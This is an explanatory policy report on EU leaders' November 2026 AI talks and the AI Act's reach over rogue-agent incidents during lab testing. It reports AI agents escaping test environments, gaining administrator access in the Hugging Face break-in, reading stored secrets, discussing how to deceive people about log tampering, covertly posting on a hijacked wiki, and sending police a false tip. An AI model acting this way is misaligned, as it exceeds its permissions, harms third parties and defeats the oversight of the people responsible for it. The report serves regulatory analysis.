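The leaders discussed AI behind closed doors, and most of what they said to one another is not public. Reporters relied on the plan they knew in advance, press statements, social media posts and a few second-hand accounts. The accounts agree on the broad subjects. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) describes a conversation with Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton about how Europe could build an AI industry and still develop the technology responsibly. Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026), in the Irish Examiner, reports that the leaders debated regulation, global governance and AI's growing influence.

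Kalaycı (2026), in *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir*, a report for a small Turkish news site, adds that they covered AI's effects on jobs and democracy, and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. The report needs some caution because Kalaycı also says that John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, attended the meeting, which looks like a mix-up. But its list of subjects fits Costa's agenda well enough.

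### Hinton's warning

On 11 November, two days before the meeting, Paul Christiano finished a series of lectures named after Hinton in Toronto. Christiano is an American researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. According to Kalaycı, he saw a high risk of people losing control of AI within three years, and thought the risk over the next 6 to 12 months was already worth taking seriously.

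The lectures clearly affected Hinton. He had been telling people that AI might become cleverer than them within ten years, but Christiano was talking about the next 18 months, which Hinton called frightening. Hinton planned to pass the warning on to the leaders in Dublin, according to *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish article based on a report in The Telegraph.

Hinton's ten years referred to AI overtaking human intelligence, while Christiano's three years referred to people losing control of it. Sanganee's headline about AI killing us in three years is a much stronger claim than Christiano's. Christiano did say that countless people could die if AI took control, but he was warning of a high risk of losing control, not forecasting that everyone would be dead by 2029.

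Burne reported the morning after the meeting that Hinton had warned humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI. Hinton still thinks people can prevent that failure.

He has explained the reasoning many times since he left Google. Developers give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps. More control, such as more computers, money or access, helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent may try to get it even though nobody asked it to. People can stop such an agent as long as they understand what it is doing. If it becomes much cleverer than they are, it may anticipate their attempts to stop it or persuade them not to try.

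The librarian's booking agent needed only a calendar and an email account to arrange one evening's talk. An agent told to run the whole library for years would have more use for extra passwords, and would do its job worse if the librarian took them away. Hinton worries about agents of this second kind, with abilities far beyond today's.

Christiano used the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, which makes his lectures the most direct known link between that incident and what Hinton planned to say in Dublin. According to Sanganee, Christiano described how OpenAI's models got onto the internet, gained administrator access and discussed how to convince people that they had not tampered with the logs. He thought the models had been intent on overcoming security measures and indifferent to people, and he wondered whether future models would treat people as obstacles too.

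The break-in supports part of this argument, because agents with a narrow goal went on to seek more access. It is weaker evidence about what would happen next, since some of the agents refused to take part and staff stopped the others once they noticed them.

Much therefore depends on how fast the models improve, and Christiano's dates are one researcher's judgement. Someone could accept METR's assessment that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk and still be alarmed about 2028.

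Hinton had given similar warnings throughout the autumn. On 16 September, after a closed meeting at the US Capitol, he said there was perhaps a year left to set limits, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Ο νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026) reported that in early November he said an AI "Chernobyl" was coming and that it might have been better never to have developed AI. The Chernobyl accident turned many Europeans against nuclear power, so he seems to have meant a disaster bad enough to change how the public sees the whole AI industry.

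A week after the summit he told Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News that developers were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. He was also pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Moody's objection to "rogue" also applies to "alien beings".

### Should AI need approval, as medicines do?

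Hinton wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before anyone uses it, and he has compared this with how regulators examine medicines before they go on sale. Kalaycı presents the idea as Hinton's general position, not as something he said in the session, but it is the clearest proposal connected with either guest.

Hinton's proposal would shift the burden of proof. If a regulator may step in only after finding a danger, a model that nobody has examined properly can stay on the market, whereas under his proposal it would have to wait until it had been examined. But like the testing in the Call for Control, the proposal would not prevent break-ins that happen during the tests.

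The comparison with medicines could help to close that gap. A drug company in the EU needs permission to start testing a medicine on people, as well as to sell it. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to show that its test environment was secure before letting a model with reduced safeguards practise hacking there. Nobody is reported to have put this version of the comparison to the leaders.

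Deciding what would count as proof is harder. Regulators have judged clinical trials for decades, yet some rare side effects still appear only after a medicine is on sale. The methods for judging AI are much less settled. Even Anthropic's own risk report did not satisfy METR, and Anthropic had more information about its models than any regulator would. A strict regulator might therefore approve no frontier models, while a lenient one might approve models based on tests that miss rare failures, which would lead the public to trust those models too much.

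### Mensch's case for European models

According to Kalaycı, the message of the session with Mensch was that Europe should develop its own AI models and depend less on foreign ones. Mensch has a commercial interest in this, because a government that wants a European model will probably look at Mistral first. The argument therefore needs checking, though it may still be right. Costa, who has no such commercial interest, agreed with much of it.

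European models would not end Europe's dependence on foreign chips. The EU's Chips Act is meant to double the bloc's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but Reuters, in a report carried by Dunya News, said the EU looked likely to miss that goal.

Neither Kalaycı nor Xinhua reports any remark by Mensch in Dublin about safety or rogue agents. His company had signed the Paris Call four days earlier, publicly accepting that developers should be able to shut down their models. But he has been sceptical of the kind of future Hinton fears. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and he may have changed his mind.

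The EU could combine the two guests' ideas by paying for European models and requiring every developer, European or foreign, to prove that its models are safe. Mistral would then need approval too, and it has less money than OpenAI to spend on getting it. The success of this approach would depend largely on whether the leaders held a European company to the same standard after spending billions to help it catch up.

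### What the leaders said in public

Costa came closest to addressing safety. He stressed the importance of supervision and of international cooperation on AI governance, Xinhua reported. He did not say what kind of supervision he meant. It could mean that the Commission should enforce the AI Act firmly, that governments should inspect frontier models themselves, or just that a person should monitor what an agent does. These would affect a company like OpenAI very differently.

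He was more specific about the economy. He said Europe had to adopt AI faster, reduce its critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment. He expected the EU's next long-term budget, in particular a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive role.

Von der Leyen estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider ambitions in technological sovereignty. The seven planned gigafactories, at about €30 billion, would account for 6% of that. Xinhua reports no figure for safety work, such as testing models or monitoring agents, although this would cost far less than data centres. Xinhua also doesn't report von der Leyen saying anything about safety. She had signed the Call for Control in September, so this probably reflects what she or the reporter chose to emphasise that day rather than a change of mind.

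Macron's emphasis changed more visibly. On Monday he launched the Paris Call and wrote about real risks to collective security. On Friday he posted on X about investment and faster decisions, and wrote that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. He may have felt that he had already dealt with safety.

Martin's clearest known statement on control also comes from before the meeting. He endorsed the Call for Control at the UN in September. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) treated his endorsement as a demand for greater oversight of advanced models. (Taoiseach is the Irish title for the prime minister.) As host, he had a good opportunity to argue for this in November, but it is unclear whether he did.

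Xinhua quotes no leader on the incidents themselves. Reuters and Stanciuc both published before the leaders had finished, and they mention the rogue agents as background, in their own words.

The break-ins probably came up. Several of the leaders had signed the Call for Control, which mentions such cases, and Hinton had just heard a lecturer discuss the Hugging Face break-in. But the public cannot tell who raised the subject or what anyone proposed to do about it.

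### Where they disagreed

The leaders did not openly disagree about safety in their public statements, partly because the statements were so general, and hardly anybody opposes supervision or cooperation. Disagreement would be more likely over a specific measure, such as a duty to report every break-in by an agent or a ban on testing certain models online, but no leader is on record as proposing one that day.

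The dispute that reached the press was over the long-term budget. Governments can disagree about whether that budget should protect farm subsidies or fund gigafactories and still all say that AI should be safe.

The sharper contrast was between Macron's call for speed and Hinton's call for proof. Macron was talking about investment decisions, not about releasing unchecked models, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but they could easily conflict in practice. If European developers had to wait months for an independent body to approve each new model, faster funding would not shorten that wait.

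### Ukraine joins the programme

The leaders had planned to spend Friday mainly on AI. On Thursday, two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, flew to Dublin from talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow to meet Zelensky, who was there for the European Political Community summit. The organisers then added Ukraine as a second major topic. Before the session, a senior EU official expected the leaders to discuss Europe's part in the peace negotiations and the security guarantees the EU could offer after a ceasefire.

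The leaders still discussed AI, probably before Ukraine. Euronews was describing the AI discussion in the past tense by 2.24 pm Irish time, and Costa announced the outcome on Ukraine that afternoon. Ukraine was added a day before the meeting, so its time had to come from other subjects, though it is hard to say how much came from AI. Safety was the second half of the AI agenda, so any cut to the discussion would have affected it most.

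The firmest decision of the day was also about Ukraine. Costa announced that the EU institutions and five countries, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, would form a team to represent Europe in the peace talks. He announced nothing comparable on AI safety, though the Ukraine decision shows that an informal meeting can produce a definite result when the leaders are in a hurry and know what they want.

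### What came out of the meeting

The leaders adopted no conclusions, and none of the public accounts mentions a request to the Commission to do anything about agents. What they did produce was a set of dates:

| When | What should happen | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 November 2026 | A financing proposal for Europe's technological ambitions | Von der Leyen |
| 2 December 2026 | "Tech Creators", a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris, with Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, as hosts | Macron |
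| 5 February 2027 | The leaders' return to AI, at Alden Biesen in Belgium | Costa |
| 2027, no exact date | A Social Summit with AI's impact on society as a central theme | Costa |

The first two dates are about money and industry and fell within three weeks of the meeting. The discussion most likely to deal with safety comes twelve weeks after Dublin. Kalaycı gives the exact day and place, while Xinhua gives only the month.

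Twelve weeks is quick by EU standards, but Hinton said in September that there was perhaps a year left to set limits, and almost five months of that year will have passed by the end of those twelve weeks. The leaders' informal retreat in February 2026 was also at Alden Biesen. If the 2027 meeting follows the same format, it will again end without conclusions, and any formal request to the Commission would have to wait for a regular summit in the spring.

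The Social Summit will probably focus on work, the main subject of EU social policy. This is a reasonable theme, since many Europeans worry more about losing their jobs to AI than about an agent breaking into a server. But that focus would do little about agents that exceed their permissions.

### After Dublin

The Commission held its Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November, four days after the leaders met. According to the Irish presidency, the event closed the European AI Innovation Month, which had opened in Dublin in October. It is named after a Commission strategy to get more European businesses and public bodies to use AI. That strategy makes agent safety more urgent because it increases the number of organisations whose accounts and files an agent can reach.

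On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Costa had asked for something close to this in New York two months earlier, but without a deadline.

Guterres cannot make governments meet that deadline. A framework would also have little effect on frontier models without the US and China, and neither had signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Still, his timetable gives the EU leaders something definite to discuss in February. They could decide which powers an independent overseer should have, for example whether it could inspect a model that a company uses only internally. They would then have about nine months to persuade everyone else.

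## What can the EU do under the law it has?

The leaders did not ask for a new law on AI agents at the Dublin summit, so for now the EU has to deal with rogue agents mainly through the AI Act. The act's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and go into many products, have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

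Lawmakers seem to have written these rules for finished products. If the librarian's booking agent ran on a model sold in Europe and broke into another library's computers, most of the legal questions would be easy to answer. The Hugging Face break-in is harder because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. It is also a good test of how far the law reaches because it is the best documented of the incidents.

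### Did the model pose a systemic risk?

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control and hacking among these harms.

The usual test for systemic risk is how much computing went into training. The Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), which is not much by the standards of 2026. If each of the 100,000 chips in one of the EU's planned gigafactories did 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would pass the threshold after 10^25 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

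A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is safe despite its size. The Commission can also apply the strict rules to a smaller model if it is capable enough.

OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are almost certainly over the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under a literal reading of that definition, OpenAI's research model was not legally a general-purpose model, however much computing went into it.

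### Was it on the European market?

The rules cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are, so OpenAI isn't exempt for being American. However, the duties for the riskiest models begin only when a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the main model in the break-in was never put on the market.

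*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the other model as unreleased, but not GPT-5.6 Sol. If European customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI had the full set of duties for it. A case over GPT-5.6 Sol would be smaller, though, because its agents played the smaller part in the break-in.

OpenAI's best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model reaches the market or goes into service. (The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the text.) Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so Article 2(8) appears to apply. If it does, OpenAI did not have to send the Commission an incident report for the research model.

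### Was it a serious incident, and who had to report it?

If the exemption does not apply, Article 55 requires the provider, here OpenAI, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting.

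Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify, because nobody was hurt and a library of AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the break-in seriously harmed property or, if any of the private data belonged to Europeans, that the agents violated those people's right to data protection.

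The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that helps companies comply with the Act, fits the break-in much better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches directly. It also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
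| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI's investigators linked their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The company told the public on 21 July, so it could easily have met that deadline. It would then have had to update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These reports must cover the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, and OpenAI published most of that information in August anyway.

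It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face. It did file one on the old German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts there in two months. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

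The wiki case also shows a gap in the deadlines. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the four categories clearly applies. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the case anyway, but filing a report was not an admission that it had to.

### What companies promised in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the work on the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

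Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always examine, along with hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, they have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. They should consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has. That list is sensible for agents, because Claude Mythos 5's tendency to explain away warning signs mattered as much in Anthropic's break-ins as its skill at hacking.

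Signatories then decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they should not go on developing, selling or using the model. They set their own standard of what is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge it.

Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their defences should stop. They must also let qualified outside evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. To catch incidents they might have missed, they must follow media reports and research, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems.

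OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories also included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

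### What the Commission can demand

The Commission adopted its rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July 2026, the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The rules are stronger than one might expect.

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company may then have to hand over source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or give the evaluators access to the computers that run the model. The evaluators can demand as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which should make it harder for the company to prepare a model for the test.

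If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep the model off the EU market while it investigates, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs evidence that the company appears to have broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

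This threat is powerful against a company that wants to sell in Europe, but much weaker when the company only uses a model internally, since there are no sales to stop. The Commission's right to inspect such a model is also uncertain, because the right covers general-purpose models, and an internal model may not meet the Act's definition of one.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers can see most of the evidence. A full case will probably take far longer than 21 days. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it about two years later.

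### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover. The Commission can set a lower fine, and it would have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

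A company can be liable whether it acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, or to determine the agents' goals. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. Suppose the company with €10 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU. Two months without European sales would cost it about €333 million in revenue, and more if customers then moved to another supplier.

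### From questions to a possible investigation

By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests also covered outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

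Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had asked OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic about the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. At the International AI Summit in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests but did not name the companies.

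On 4 December, three weeks after the leaders' meeting, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. By 6 December, then, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against either company.

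Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. The answer could matter a lot because the Act is about risks to the EU, and a case with a European victim would be easier to defend in court.

### Does testing escape the AI Act?

Lawyers had doubts about the research exemption long before the break-ins. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025) listed the exemption's limits among the law's open questions.

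OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that Article 2(8) of the Act covers them, because it exempts testing before release and the break-ins happened during tests. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an article for the German think tank CEP, concludes that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also says that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation", so a company could fairly argue that it had no reason to read the law differently.

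If a failed test could bring a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, some companies might test less or examine the results less closely.

The Commission has a good argument that the law covers testing before release if a company later sells the model. A developer has to assess and reduce a model's risks before putting it on the market, and can only do that during development. The Code applies this duty throughout the model's life, including before release. Careless testing could therefore breach the duties for the finished product. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The rule on notifying the Commission also supports this argument, since a company often knows before training ends that a model will pass the computing threshold.

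This reply would cover the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into other organisations' systems in January, because Anthropic later released that model. It applies less easily to OpenAI's research model, because there was no finished product to assess.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, offers a way to cover such models. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and wrote the paper before any of the 2026 break-ins. He starts from Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, which says that a model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use of it in the EU, so a model that OpenAI's European staff used for their daily work could fall under the Act even if no customer had access to it.

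The argument would close a large part of the gap, but it has weak points. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Testing a model also may not amount to putting it into service. Pistillo himself reads Article 2(8) as covering the time before any use, inside or outside the company, and calls the wider question open.

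Pistillo is more convincing on the exemption for scientific research, which covers only models whose sole purpose is science. To separate science from product development, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A small model that researchers train to study deception would qualify, but a model that helps to improve a company's next product would not. OpenAI would struggle to describe its test as controlled after its agents had reached the internet. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, since some pure science happens on a huge scale, for example at CERN's particle collider.

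Two other arguments might help the Commission. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did act outside the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an escape poorly. The second is that OpenAI has to protect the models it already sells and the computers they depend on. According to The Next Web, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, inside OpenAI. If any of them gave access to a model on sale in Europe, OpenAI might have failed in that duty no matter which model did the damage. OpenAI says its products were unaffected, so the Commission would need evidence from inside the company.

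Both companies could also argue that the Commission may not punish them for the known break-ins, which all happened before it gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August. The duties themselves had applied for a year by then, as Tech Policy Press noted. This defence would not cover a misleading answer to a letter received in October.

On the wording alone, OpenAI has the better case on its research model, and the Commission on models that were on sale or being prepared for sale. The exemption is weakest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already been on the market for months when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during a test. But that incident was one of the least harmful, and it did so little harm that Anthropic probably had no duty to report it.

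Even if the exemption holds, Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection law. If agents take Europeans' personal data, national data protection authorities can investigate, and their maximum fines are higher, at 4% of turnover or €20 million. But these authorities have no general power to inspect how a developer contains its agents.

### What would close the gap

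The quickest remedy is for the Commission to explain how companies should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release. Küsters wants it to do this through the Code or in separate guidance. That could happen within months, and companies that have already promised to report incidents would find it awkward to refuse. But guidance cannot overrule the Act, so a company such as Meta, which has not signed the Code, could keep relying on Article 2(8).

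A firm rule would need an amendment. Parliament and the governments could end the exemption when a model under test acts on a computer system outside the developer's control. Ordinary research would stay exempt, but a developer would have to report a break-in even if it never planned to sell the model. To prevent break-ins as well, the amendment would have to require developers to secure the test environment and monitor the agents while they run. The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the AI Act in about eight months, although it postponed duties, which is easier than adding them.

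Lawmakers would also have to change what counts as a serious incident. Arnold and Llerena found a similar problem in American state laws. In California, New York and Illinois, three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm, so the authorities learn about a danger only after it has hurt someone. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report loss of control even without harm, along with surprising new abilities and security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest short first notices, regular summary reports for less urgent cases and strict confidentiality. Rules like these would give a company a clear deadline for reporting a case like the German wiki.

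Somebody then has to check the reports. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and ordinary flights. The AI Office is small for this job. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, whereas Anthropic alone had 481 million transcripts to search. The European Commission plans an EU centre for evaluating models but does not expect it to start work until 2027.

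The AI Office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may be more useful than its size suggests. Employees at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet in May, two months before the company told anyone outside. Nobody inside the company noticed some other incidents, such as the German wiki, which outside researchers discovered. The five-day reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, so a duty to monitor agents during tests would do more good than a shorter deadline.
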